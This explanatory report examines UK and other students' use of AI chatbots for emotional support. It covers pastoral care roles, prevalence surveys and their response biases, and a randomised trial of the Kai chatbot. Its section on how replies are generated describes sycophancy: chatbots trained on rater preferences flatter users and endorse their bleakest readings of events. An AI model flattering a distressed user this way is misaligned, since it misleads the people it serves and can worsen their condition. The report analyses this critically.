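# Students' use of AI chatbots for emotional support at university, and the limits of simulated empathy in pastoral care

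## Pastoral care at university and the chatbots students use

Pastoral care at a university is the non-clinical support that tutors, advisers, residence staff and chaplains give to students. They listen, help with practical problems and direct students to specialists. Counselling services and the health service work alongside them and take over when a student needs more support. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, students have also been able to turn to chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. A student can open one at three in the morning, describe a failed exam or a breakup, and get a warm, fluent answer within seconds.

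People who work in universities disagree about whether it is good for students to use chatbots for emotional support. Some think chatbots give real help where people are scarce. Others think a machine's expressions of sympathy are not care, however well they read. Those who take a middle position would let chatbots comfort and inform students but not counsel or diagnose them. All these views rest on assumptions about what university staff do for a student in distress and what happens inside a chatbot when it produces a kind sentence.

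### Who supports students

Job titles differ between universities, and the pattern described here is mainly British. Academics and students are unsure what "pastoral" covers, according to *Clear delineation of roles*, guidance from the British higher-education body Advance HE. Some students therefore avoid staff who could have helped them, while others bring a mental health crisis to a lecturer who has no training for it.

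The personal tutor is an academic who follows a student's progress and is often the first person the student tells about a problem. At night, students can also turn to residence or security staff. *A Competency Framework for Responding to Students in Distress*, the Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce's guide for universities in England, advises all these staff to listen actively, acknowledge how the student feels, judge how serious the distress is, name a suitable service and record the conversation. Staff should also remember that the first cause a student mentions may not be the main one, and watch for changes in behaviour or engagement, since some students never tell anyone they are struggling. A tutor should not act as the student's counsellor, and Advance HE considers that role inappropriate even for an academic who is a qualified counsellor.

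Wellbeing advisers do this sort of work full time. At Royal Holloway, they sort queries by need and urgency, give non-clinical advice and refer students on. Mental health advisers typically coordinate support for students whose difficulties are more serious or long-lasting. Many come from nursing, social work, occupational therapy or psychology, as their professional network, UMHAN, wrote on the higher-education site Wonkhe. Glasgow Caledonian University's *Mental health advice* describes the adviser as a student's point of contact for the whole degree, who can offer interventions as well as guidance but is not a counsellor.

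Counselling is more formal. *University and College Counselling Services* (2017), guidance from BACP, the largest professional body for counsellors in the UK, describes it as a systematic process of reflection and action, often over several sessions, through which the counsellor helps a client towards lasting change. Counsellors first assess whether counselling suits the person. They protect confidentiality but may not promise it absolutely, and they must explain its limits at the outset. They do not run an emergency service, so BACP refers emergencies to a GP (a family doctor), the local crisis team or a hospital emergency department.

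Chaplains are the least clinical of these people and often the least hurried. Nottingham Trent University's *Chaplaincy* describes chaplains who see students of any faith or none about homesickness, loneliness, breakups and bereavement, with no time limit. The University of Melbourne's *Pastoral and spiritual care* similarly describes chaplains as offering a safe and confidential space for questions, feelings or plain conversation, and separates this from counselling and therapy, which are specific forms of care. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (Wester, Cox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chaplains by their purpose, which is to accompany a person through suffering or doubt rather than to diagnose or fix them.

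### One student, four kinds of help

Take a second-year student who failed an exam in January. She sleeps four hours a night, has stopped going to seminars and tells her flatmates that she is busy.

Her tutor notices the absences and asks her to come in. He listens, tells her that shame is a common reaction to failing, and explains how the resit works. He is giving her emotional support, which consists of listening, comfort, encouragement and everyday advice. It isn't offered as treatment for a condition, and a good friend could provide most of it.

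A fortnight later she is no better, so the tutor tells her about the wellbeing service and how to book, which is known as signposting. The next step depends on where she studies. At the University of Bristol, a student books a wellbeing appointment to find out about a referral to a counsellor, according to the university's *Our counsellors and mental health advisers*. At Oxford, 54% of counselling clients in 2024-25 referred themselves, according to the University of Oxford's *University Counselling Service Annual Report* (2026). Suppose she gets four sessions with a counsellor, and they discuss why one failed exam feels like proof that she does not belong at university. This is counselling, a structured helping relationship with a trained practitioner who is accountable for it. If counselling had been the wrong fit, staff at a university such as Sheffield Hallam University would have helped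 her look for something else, perhaps a workshop, a mental health adviser, help with study skills or longer therapy in the National Health Service (NHS).

Suppose she still cannot sleep and has lost interest in everything. A GP asks how long this has gone on, whether she is eating and drinking normally, and whether she has thought of killing herself. The GP may also order a blood test, because an underactive thyroid can cause similar symptoms. Deciding whether she has depression is a diagnosis, which is for a qualified clinician to make. Treatment is care aimed at the condition itself, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy or an antidepressant, and a clinician reviews whether it is working. University staff can help students get both. Advisers at the University of Bath may refer a student to NHS services after an assessment, and the psychiatrist attached to the University of Oxford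 counselling service saw 171 students in 2024-25.

This sequence does not apply when the student is in immediate danger. If she tells a staff member that she feels suicidal and has a plan, the Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce expects that person to contact the emergency services or campus security at once, following the university's protocol. In general, escalation means handing a conversation that shows possible risk over to a human who can act.

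### Demand and waiting times

*Student mental health in 2025* (2026), an analysis for TASO, a British research centre on equality in higher education, reports that 18.9% of about 10,000 UK undergraduates surveyed in early 2025 said they had a mental health difficulty, up from 6.1% in 2017. The exact level is uncertain because the difficulties are self-reported and only about one in ten of the students invited took part. The rise is harder to dismiss because the same survey has run every year, although part of it may come from greater willingness to report a difficulty.

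Waits for university counselling are shorter than the public argument suggests. The University of Oxford aims to give each student a first assessment within 15 working days. It met this target for 74% of them in 2024-25, down from 81% the year before, and saw 34% within five days. In 2024-25, 8.7% of its students had counselling. Oxford is hardly typical, since it has counsellors on site in 19 of its colleges as well as a central service, but American waits are also short. Bruns, LeViness and colleagues, in *Annual Survey for Reporting Period July 1, 2024 through June 30, 2025*, gathered answers from 488 directors of counselling centres, nearly all in the United States, and found an average wait of 7.9 days for a first therapy appointment.

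Phelan writes in *Higher education needs a plan in place for student “pastoral” use* that waits for therapeutic support often exceed ten weeks. Some universities may well be that slow, and students can wait again for longer-term therapy after a first appointment, but ten weeks is a poor guide to how long the average student waits to be seen initially. In the survey by Bruns and colleagues, 80.8% of directors had difficulty meeting demand, and their most common response was to space appointments two weeks apart. Two thirds of centres relied on outside companies for crisis support after hours. A student who is miserable at midnight but not in danger may not think to call a crisis line, which leaves many hours when even a prompt appointment system can't help.

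### General-purpose, companion and wellbeing chatbots

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are conversational AIs built for many tasks, not mainly for comfort. But a student using one for an essay can turn to personal problems just by changing the subject. HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), by a senior tutor at Nottingham, describes how students move from using chatbots for coursework to seeking life advice and emotional support.

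Companion chatbots are designed for users to form relationships with. Replika and Character.AI let a user talk to a simulated friend, partner or invented character with a consistent personality. Their makers have a commercial reason to bring users back, and Phelan objects that such products rarely steer a conversation towards a natural end.

A wellbeing chatbot is one that its developers have built and tested for mental health or wellbeing support, such as Kai, Flourish or Wayhaven. Some older ones, such as Woebot, chose their replies from scripts that people had written in advance. Developers could check every sentence before a user saw it, but the replies were somewhat stiff. Chatbots that run on language models answer more flexibly, but nobody can read all their possible replies beforehand.

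These types of chatbot overlap. A student can instruct a general-purpose chatbot to play a devoted friend, and it then works much like a companion. But the distinction matters when interpreting evidence. Good results from a trial of a wellbeing chatbot with exercises and safety checks are not evidence that Replika is safe or helpful, nor does harm from a companion show that a narrower product is dangerous.

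### How a comforting reply is generated

Most of these chatbots run on a large language model, a program that calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. Suppose a student types that she has failed her exam and cannot face her flatmates. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of starting the reply. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If the reply so far is "That sounds", the next token might be "really" with a probability of 50%, "so" with 20% and "like" with 10% (the numbers are invented). A paragraph of consolation takes about a hundred of these steps.

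The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers whenever it predicts the next token badly. That text includes novels, advice columns and forums where strangers console one another, so the model learns to reproduce how people write to someone who is upset, as well as how they quarrel and mock. After this stage alone, the model may continue a sad message with more sadness or with ridicule.

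In the second stage the engineers turn this text predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, and then on ratings. In the classic version of the method, people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that matches those choices, by the rule

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

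If two replies have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one. If reply A scores one point higher, about 73% of raters would choose it. The engineers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the text it produced before the adjustment. Developers now also use ratings from other AI models, often based on written principles. In both cases, the chatbot becomes more likely to produce the kinds of replies that the ratings favour.

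Raters tend to like warmth, so training makes chatbots warm. Many raters also like to hear that they are right. A student might write that all her flatmates hate her. A chatbot could say that this must hurt and that she deserves better friends, or it could say that this must hurt and ask what happened and whether there could be another reason for their silence. If 55% of raters choose the first reply, the reward model scores it only about 0.2 points higher. But training applies that small preference over a great many conversations, so the chatbot develops a general tendency to agree.

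Both replies contain validation: they tell the student that her feelings make sense. Only the first also accepts, without evidence, that the flatmates hate her. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests. Phelan traces it to the same use of human feedback. Developers train against it, but it is hard to remove without losing some of the warmth, because the same sentence often contains both. Sycophancy can put a student who is unwell at risk.

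Researchers call the warm part of such replies simulated empathy, meaning language that expresses understanding and concern but comes from a system not known to feel either. In a text chat, the system receives only the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, in products with a memory, some notes from earlier chats. If the student who failed the exam types that she is fine, just tired, the chatbot receives only those words and perhaps a note about the exam. Her tutor can see her face, hear her flat voice and notice that she has missed three weeks of classes. He can also ring the wellbeing service while she is with him. A chatbot can contact a service only if someone has connected it to one staffed by people, and it cannot visit her to check on her.

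Wester and colleagues asked 18 university chaplains in four Nordic countries to use a ChatGPT tool to build chatbots for fictional students, one of them grieving. Some chaplains were cautiously hopeful, but most focused on the limits. They found that the replies came too fast, were too long and asked too many questions, leaving none of the space that a chaplain tries to give. A developer could fix some of this by slowing down or shortening the replies, but the missing information would be harder to supply.

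### The questionnaires researchers use

Studies of chatbots and distress mostly rely on short questionnaires that people fill in about themselves.

The PHQ-9 measures symptoms of depression. It has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. Clinicians commonly treat a score of 10 or more as a reason to assess someone further. The last question is about thoughts of death or self-harm.

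The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and a total of 0 to 21, and 10 is again the usual threshold.

The World Health Organization's WHO-5 measures wellbeing using five positive statements, such as having felt cheerful. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better, whereas on the other two scales they are worse.

The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the best-known measure of loneliness. The full version has 20 items, and the short form has three, which ask how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated. Some studies just ask people how lonely they feel at that moment, which picks up a change over ten minutes but may miss a change over a term.

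A high score on the PHQ-9 is not a diagnosis. The student who failed her exam might score 14 in the week of her results and 6 a month later without ever having had depression, and it would take a clinician to tell whether she had.

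## How many students use chatbots for comfort, who they are and why

In most of the recent surveys, between 15% and 33% of students report using AI for company, advice or help with their mental health. Some smaller studies found much higher shares. Comparisons between these figures need some care because the researchers asked different questions about different periods, and students usually chose whether to answer.

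### The main surveys

The figure that newspapers quote most comes from a single English university. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a survey of 2,020 of the university's students, published in *JMIR Mental Health*. One in four (25.1%, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help*, 2026) had used generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, for mental health support in the previous six months. Among students with very low wellbeing, the figure was more than a third. Waterman's *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that only 8.6% of respondents saw the AI as a personal therapist or coach, so most users seem to have thought of it as something less formal.

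Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) reported a lower figure in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, written for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) and based on a national poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Asked what they had used AI for "this academic year", 15% ticked the option for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness. Separately, 8% ticked counselling or therapy provided solely by AI, and 4% ticked counselling or therapy provided partly by AI. Students could tick several options, so between 15% and 27% ticked at least one of these three. The 8% figure is better evidence that some students think of these conversations as counselling or therapy than that they received either.

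The highest of the British figures comes from Cibyl, a research company that surveys students and recent graduates every year. In its 2026 study, 33% of respondents used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, according to Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026). When Cibyl asked where they had turned when struggling, 18% named a chatbot.

In the United States, researchers analysed answers from 675 students in the 2024–25 round of the Healthy Minds Study, an annual web survey of student mental health. About 18% had used AI for mental health, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study finds highly distressed students use AI for mental health*. Fordham University, where one of the researchers works, says all 675 attended either an art and design school or a large public university. The sample therefore does not represent American higher education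 as a whole.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) has the best sample, although it covers young people in general, not only students. Its participants came from the survey panel of the research institute RAND, which recruits adults from randomly drawn household addresses and under-18s through their families. In November 2025, 24.1% of panel members aged 18 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health at least once.

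Two studies of narrower groups found even higher rates. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, recruited first-year applied psychology students in Belgium, who earned course credit for taking part. Of the 181 who agreed, 73 had used a chatbot for their mental health. Daswani, Wong Koo and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT for mental health support*, found that 259 of 392 students at the University of British Columbia had used ChatGPT in this way.

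| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates | Friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness, this academic year | 15% |
| Mass General Brigham | 675 students at two US institutions | AI for mental health | 18% |
| Cibyl, in Wonkhe | 4,637 UK students and recent graduates | A chatbot as somewhere they turned when struggling | 18% |
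| Cibyl, in Wonkhe | The same people | An AI tool to help manage mental health | 33% |
| McBain and colleagues | 322 Americans aged 18 to 21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 24% |
| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one UK university | Mental health support, past six months | 25% |
| Bernaerts and colleagues | 181 psychology students in Belgium | Any use of a chatbot for mental health support | 40% |
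| Daswani and colleagues | 392 students at one Canadian university | ChatGPT for mental health | 66% |

Use seems to be growing quickly. McBain and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that the share who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, though the wording of the two surveys differed slightly.

### Why the figures differ

The same conversation with a chatbot can count as use in one survey and not in another, depending on the wording of the question. A student who has failed an exam might ask ChatGPT how to tell her parents and feel calmer after reading the reply. If she is later asked in a survey whether she has used AI for mental health support, she may well say no, since she was asking about her parents. She would probably tick a box for friendship, company or advice, but not one for counselling or therapy. She would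 certainly say yes to the question in the RAND survey, which explained mental health advice as advice for when a person feels sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

Surveys of school-age children suggest how much the wording of a question could affect the results. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to a chatbot for mental health support. Figures from McBain and colleagues imply a share of about 16% among Americans aged 12 to 17. The American survey asked a broad question about everyday feelings, which probably explains part of this fivefold gap, though American teenagers may also use chatbots more.

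The survey questions also cover different periods. A question about whether students have "ever" used a chatbot this way counts someone who tried it once two years ago. The Bath question covered the previous six months. Students who answered the HEPI poll in December were looking back over about three months of term, which may be one reason its figure is the lowest in the table. None of these headline figures distinguishes regular use from a single try. In the RAND survey, 42.8% of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, or about one in twelve of all the young people surveyed. Use was less frequent among the Belgian students: 68.5% of users rarely had such conversations, 9.6% had them weekly and none had them daily. Most conversations lasted under fifteen minutes.

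A survey about ChatGPT and mental health will probably appeal most to students who have used ChatGPT for this purpose, and psychology students may be unusually willing to discuss their feelings, including with a chatbot. The figures of 40% and 66% are therefore poor estimates for students at large. These biases would inflate the figures, but an unknown number of students are too ashamed to admit this use even on an anonymous form, which has the opposite effect.

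### What a 9% response rate does to the Bath figure

The Bath survey had 2,020 respondents, a response rate of 9.1%, which implies that the researchers invited about 22,200 students. Of those who answered, 25.1%, or about 507, had used AI for mental health support. The share among all invited students could therefore be anywhere from about 2.3%, if none of the non-respondents had done so, to about 93%, if all of them had.

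Neither extreme, 2.3% or 93%, is believable. The share would be 2.3% only if every user at the university had answered the survey and just 7% of non-users had. It would be 93% only if every non-user had answered and just one user in forty had. Students mostly ignore survey invitations for reasons that apply to users and non-users alike, such as a deadline or a full inbox. Other surveys, which recruited people in other ways, also found shares far above 2.3%.

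A milder bias is quite possible, and its effect is easy to work out. Let *s* be the share of users among those who answered, and suppose that users were *k* times as likely to answer as non-users. Then

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With *s* at 0.251 and *k* at 1, the true share is 25%. If users were twice as likely as non-users to answer, it falls to 14%. If they were half as likely, it rises to 40%. Either is conceivable, because students interested in the subject are more likely to open the survey, but those who feel too low to answer emails are less likely to, and low wellbeing goes with more use. The Bath researchers warn that the results may not hold for students elsewhere in the UK, and are preparing a national study at several universities.

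To get a more representative sample, researchers could draw students at random from the registers of many universities and follow up those who do not reply, which would leave less room for self-selection. McBain and colleagues got answers from 1,009 of the 1,727 young people they invited, or 58.4%. Ignoring their statistical weights, the same worst-case calculation for their overall figure of 19.2% gives a range from 11% to 53%, which is still wide but far narrower than 2.3% to 93%. Researchers could also compare respondents with the whole student body on characteristics such as age, sex and subject, and give more weight to the groups that answered least. Stephenson and Armstrong did this for gender, type of institution and year of study, among other things. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured, for instance if people who take online polls also spend more time with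 chatbots.

A large sample doesn't solve the problem. With 2,020 answers, chance could move the Bath result by about two percentage points either way. The RAND figure for ages 18 to 21 rests on 322 people and could be off by five points or more. It is still the more trustworthy of the two as an estimate for its own population, and the closeness of the two results is reassuring. A fair guess for UK students is between one in seven and one in three, depending mostly on how strictly one defines the behaviour.

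### Students in distress use chatbots more

At Bath, use of chatbots for comfort was highest among students with very low wellbeing, and students with a declared disability were also more likely to report it. Similarly, in the Cibyl study, use was highest among people with low mental health and those with no friends or poor-quality friendships.

The American student data are the most detailed. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reprints the study's abstract, which gives odds ratios for using AI for mental health: 2.49 for students with severe depression, 2.04 for severe anxiety and 1.97 for suicidality (suicidal thoughts or behaviour). An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, where the odds are the share who do it divided by the share who don't. Doubling the odds raises the share to a little less than double. For example, if 15% of students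 without severe anxiety use AI for their mental health, their odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Doubling those odds gives a share of about 26%, not 30%.

Frequent use of AI for other purposes was a stronger predictor than distress, with an odds ratio between 11 and 13. This fits the Nottingham senior tutor's account of students who start by using chatbots for coursework and drift into discussing personal problems.

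The correlation between chatbot use and distress does not show that chatbots make students distressed. Distress may lead students to use chatbots, just as distressed students are more likely to seek counselling. A third factor may also cause both. For example, a student who has just moved city and knows nobody may feel low and talk to a chatbot for that reason. Heavy use may also make some students worse, for example if a sycophantic chatbot agrees with their bleakest interpretation of events. A survey that measures mood and use only once would produce the same correlation in all these cases.

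In the American data, students who used AI but never for their mental health were doing better than those who had never used it. This counts against the idea that merely using AI is bad for students, although healthier students may just be keener on new tools. To learn more, researchers would need to follow the same students over months or randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot.

Many users have also sought professional help, and seem to look for support wherever they can get it. In the American student sample, those who had ever had therapy had 2.21 times the odds of using AI for mental health, though being in therapy at the time was not clearly linked to use. Of the 73 Belgian users, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment. In the RAND survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot as well.

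### What they ask for

Students' requests are mostly modest. Among people in the Cibyl study who used AI for their mental health, 22% wanted clarity, solutions or steps for handling a difficult situation, and 19% wanted to vent. Another 11% asked for coping strategies or help with stress, anxiety or low mood, and 10% wanted something to talk to that would reply. A smaller number tracked their moods or used it as a journal. Nine of the 4,637 respondents described using AI to get through an acute crisis, when a bad answer could do the most harm.

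The Belgian students described a similar mix. About three quarters of the users had talked about personal worries and 58% about situations in their social lives. One in five had discussed intimacy or sexuality, which many students would find hard to raise with a personal tutor. Only 12% were looking for company or relief from loneliness.

These students sought comfort almost entirely from general-purpose chatbots. Of the 73 Belgian users, 70 had used ChatGPT and 19 had used My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. One had used Character.AI, and none mentioned Replika. Most students who seek comfort from a chatbot therefore probably use the one they also use for coursework, usually in its free version, even though companion chatbots attract much of the public alarm.

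Reassurance is harder to count because students rarely ask for it by name. For the University of Warwick project *Exploring university students’ experience of using conversational AI for mental health purposes*, project lead Yanyan Li interviewed 16 Warwick students for about an hour each. All were moderately or very lonely and had used AI for their mental health. They said they wanted emotional validation and someone who would listen without judging, as well as practical advice and companionship. Interviews with 16 lonely volunteers can't show how common these motives are, but they can show that a student who asks for advice may also be hoping to hear that her reaction was normal, which a tick-box survey would miss.

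### Why a chatbot and not a person

The most common reason students give for using chatbots for comfort is availability. Among the Belgian users, 63% gave constant availability as a reason. In *Why Engineering Students Turn to ChatGPT for Emotional Help*, Farooqui, Hassan and Umer surveyed 95 engineering undergraduates at a public university in a developing country, and 82.1% chose immediate availability. These students turned to ChatGPT most before final exams (49.5%) and least after them (6.3%). A counselling service with an eight-day wait, which is good by current standards, may not see a student until after the exam.

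Embarrassment is the next reason. Nearly half of the Belgian users found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person, and a third valued anonymity. Among the engineering students, 68.4% mentioned the absence of judgement or pressure. People in the Cibyl study wrote that they found it hard to talk or did not want to burden anyone, and many apologised as they wrote it, with phrases like "it's embarrassing to admit". More appointments would not remove the worry about being a burden, because a student can believe that her tutor has time for her and still feel that she shouldn't take it up.

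Only 19.2% of the Belgian users said they chose a chatbot because it was free or cheaper than professional help. Having no alternative seems to matter more where services are scarce, and about a third of the engineering students had no access to other support. In Britain, too, one person in the Cibyl study had tried twice to book counselling, found no space, and received links to the university's wellbeing page.

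Some students have no particular reason for turning to chatbots for comfort. More than a quarter of the Belgian users said they did so because they used chatbots for everything.

Many students don't use chatbots for emotional support. At the University of British Columbia, students who had not used ChatGPT for their mental health most often cited concerns about privacy, inaccurate answers and the lack of human empathy. Some people in the Cibyl study objected on ethical or environmental grounds, and a few had tried a chatbot's advice and rejected it.

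Students' opinions of chatbots are a poor guide to whether they use them. Fordham University describes a survey of 92 undergraduates who rated AI tools below family, friends and mental health professionals as sources of support, though students with less supportive families rated the tools higher. In the Cibyl study, 60% preferred counselling in person and 19% preferred it online. Users can have a higher opinion of chatbots. Among the engineering students, 43.2% considered ChatGPT about as good as other support they had tried, and 29.5% considered it better. But even a student who would much prefer to talk to a friend may use a chatbot at two in the morning because the friend is asleep. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) is consistent with this, since the students in it treated AI as a complement to other help, while adults in a national sample treated it as a substitute. The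 effect on students' friendships over a year may differ from what they intend.

### Who else they tell

According to Wonkhe, the share of people in the Cibyl surveys who turned to friends, partners or colleagues has fallen from 57% to 47% since 2021. The share who turned to family fell from 44% to 40%, and the share who turned to school or university medical teams fell from 22% to 19%. But the share who had talked to academic or teaching staff about their mental health rose from 10% to 16%.

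Cibyl's surveys can't establish that chatbots are taking the place of friends, because the sample changed too much from year to year. It had over 12,000 respondents in 2024, 6,685 in 2025 and 4,637 in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, graduates rose from 6% to 20% of the sample, full-time students fell from 86% to 64%, and people over 25 rose from about a quarter to nearly half. Graduates and part-time students have less contact with a university medical team, and older people may have different friendships, so some of the decline could come from the change in who answered.

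The same study's trends should be read with caution. Average wellbeing on the WHO-5 rose from 50.9 to 56.5 in a year, and the share with low mental health fell from 23% to 17%, but the share who worried about their mental health daily or weekly barely changed, from 49% to 48%. Wonkhe found that the extra graduates could not explain the improvement, but the published figures do not allow the same check for age or part-time study.

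The rise in students confiding in teaching staff is harder to explain by changes in the sample. Graduates and part-time students presumably see less of lecturers than full-time students do, so their growing numbers should have lowered the figure. Lecturers are therefore probably hearing more about students' mental health than they did five years ago.

A tutor who waits for a student to mention using a chatbot for emotional support will usually not find out. In the RAND survey, 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it; 28% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician. Of the 42 Belgian users with experience of therapy, 35 had not told their therapist. University mental health advisers do, however, report meeting students who use AI as a counsellor.

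## The view that chatbots give real help where people are not available

Supporters of this view point first to therapists' limited hours and to waiting lists. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, the Israeli psychologist Anat Shoshani points out that therapy sessions are weekly, but panic attacks happen at midnight and students spiral before exams. She thinks a chatbot can help while someone waits for a first appointment, between sessions, and after treatment ends, when problems may return. Shoshani, a professor at Reichman University, has the best evidence for this view, but she also has a stake in it because she is chief psychologist of Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot she has tested on students.

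*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shoshani as saying that AI seems to remove some of the barriers, such as shame, that keep people from confiding in one another. Part of that shame comes from overestimating how likely others are to judge. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which only 7% of students said they would judge a peer for seeking help, but 41% believed that others would judge them.

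The view also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that relief counts whatever produced it. The GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire records how often worry has bothered a student, but not who or what helped her to stop worrying. If she sleeps through the night for the first time in a fortnight, she benefits just as much whether a chatbot, a walk or a novel helped her. On this view, simulated empathy can be useful without any feeling behind it.

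Finally, supporters compare the chatbot with what the student would otherwise have. At two in the morning this is usually nothing, or scrolling on her phone. A chatbot could be much worse than a good counsellor and still be worth having at that hour. Shoshani claims no more than this, telling HCPLive that Kai is "not a therapist" and calling it a bridge back to human relationships and clinicians.

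### The Kai trial

The largest test with students took place in Israel in 2025. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to one of three groups for 12 weeks (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026). Of these students, 336 used Kai, a wellbeing chatbot, 331 attended face-to-face group therapy, and 328 formed a waiting-list control group, which received nothing new until the trial ended.

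Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It first asks about a student's mood, difficulties and preferences, then draws up a plan. It sends a supportive prompt in the morning and helps the student look back over the day in the evening. It also offers breathing exercises, journalling and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Students can skip all this and just talk to it. The researchers encouraged them to use Kai at least three times a week.

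A licensed clinical psychologist led each therapy group, which had about 20 members, met weekly for 90 minutes and covered similar techniques. If the time had been split equally, each student could have spoken for about four and a half minutes per session.

The change in anxiety on the GAD-7 over 12 weeks favoured the Kai group by 2.17 points over group therapy and by 2.15 points over the waiting list. Depression on the PHQ-9 improved by 1.99 points relative to the waiting list, but Kai was not clearly better than group therapy on this measure. Wellbeing on the 100-point WHO-5 rose by 9.16 points relative to the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder did not differ between the groups.

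*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, July 2026) almost certainly reports the same trial as the April paper. It has the same three groups, the same 12 weeks and nearly identical results, but it does not cite the April paper, so a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation. It gives a registration number whose entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), links to the April results and lists a final enrolment of 995. The July paper covers 977 students, with seven fewer in the Kai group, seven fewer in group therapy and four fewer on the waiting list, and does not explain why. The missing 18 hardly affect the results, but the evidence for Kai against group therapy comes from only one trial.

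### Where the two-point gap in anxiety came from

The July paper gives the average scores at the start and after 12 weeks, which show how each group moved.

| Measure | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, lower is better) | 7.22 to 6.31 | 7.47 to 8.65 | 7.50 to 8.66 |
| Depression (PHQ-9, lower is better) | 7.64 to 6.72 | 8.15 to 7.88 | 7.91 to 8.90 |
| PTSD symptoms (lower is better) | 4.25 to 3.51 | 4.39 to 3.81 | 4.57 to 4.04 |
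| Wellbeing (WHO-5, higher is better) | 54.86 to 61.40 | 52.39 to 53.10 | 52.95 to 50.39 |

Anxiety fell by 0.91 points among Kai users, but rose by 1.18 points in group therapy and by 1.16 on the waiting list. The gap between Kai and group therapy is therefore 2.09 points, and 56% of it comes from the therapy group getting worse. The waiting list's decline accounts for the same share of its gap with Kai. For wellbeing, by contrast, about 70% of Kai's lead over the waiting list comes from Kai users' own improvement.

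The two-point gap is still meaningful. Participants were randomly assigned to Kai or the waiting list, so the waiting-list results are an estimate of what would have happened to Kai users without it. If anxiety was rising among Israeli students generally, a chatbot that kept it steady would have helped them. But a student who reads that Kai "reduced anxiety by two points" will probably imagine a larger change than the 0.91 points its users experienced on a 21-point scale.

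The other students' decline is surprising, because people tend to volunteer for this kind of study when they feel particularly bad, and their scores usually fall again even if nobody helps them. Shoshani attributes the decline to a long period of stress and insecurity in Israel during the trial, when a weekly group was not enough for some students. End-of-year exams may have added to the stress. The PTSD scores fit this explanation less well because they fell in all three groups, although a scale that measures the after-effects of trauma may not pick up day-to-day worry.

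Disappointment is another possible explanation. According to Reichman University's *Participant Information Sheet*, students knew before they joined that the study was testing an AI companion, and that those on the waiting list would be offered Kai afterwards. Some presumably signed up because they wanted to use it. A student who asks for help and is told to wait three months may feel worse than one who never asked, and may also put off looking for help elsewhere. If so, any treatment would look better compared with a waiting list than compared with ordinary life.

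Users' expectations could also have improved Kai's results. They knew they were getting the new treatment, and Kai sent them weekly summaries of their progress, including changes in their symptoms, before they filled in questionnaires about those symptoms. But if they had simply been giving more positive answers to everything, their PTSD scores should also have improved more than the other groups' did, and they did not. The students in group therapy showed no obvious disappointment. They attended 10.3 of 12 sessions on average, and 91.1% of them called the sessions helpful.

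That high satisfaction makes the therapy group's anxiety result more puzzling. On average, 12 weeks with a psychologist helped these students with depression but did no more for their anxiety than being on a waiting list. Groups of 20 may be too large, or 90 minutes a week too little. The trial showed that Kai did better on anxiety than a form of group therapy that had no effect on anxiety in this trial, but it did not show that Kai can match a good counsellor. The registry also describes a second experiment, comparing Kai with weekly one-to-one sessions at the university's own counselling service. Its results would be much more useful to universities, but the entry lists none.

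### How much the difference matters

Two points on the GAD-7 is about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much students' scores vary), which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. In The Washington Times (2026), Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, accepted that the numbers in the April results had improved but doubted that people felt less anxious or depressed.

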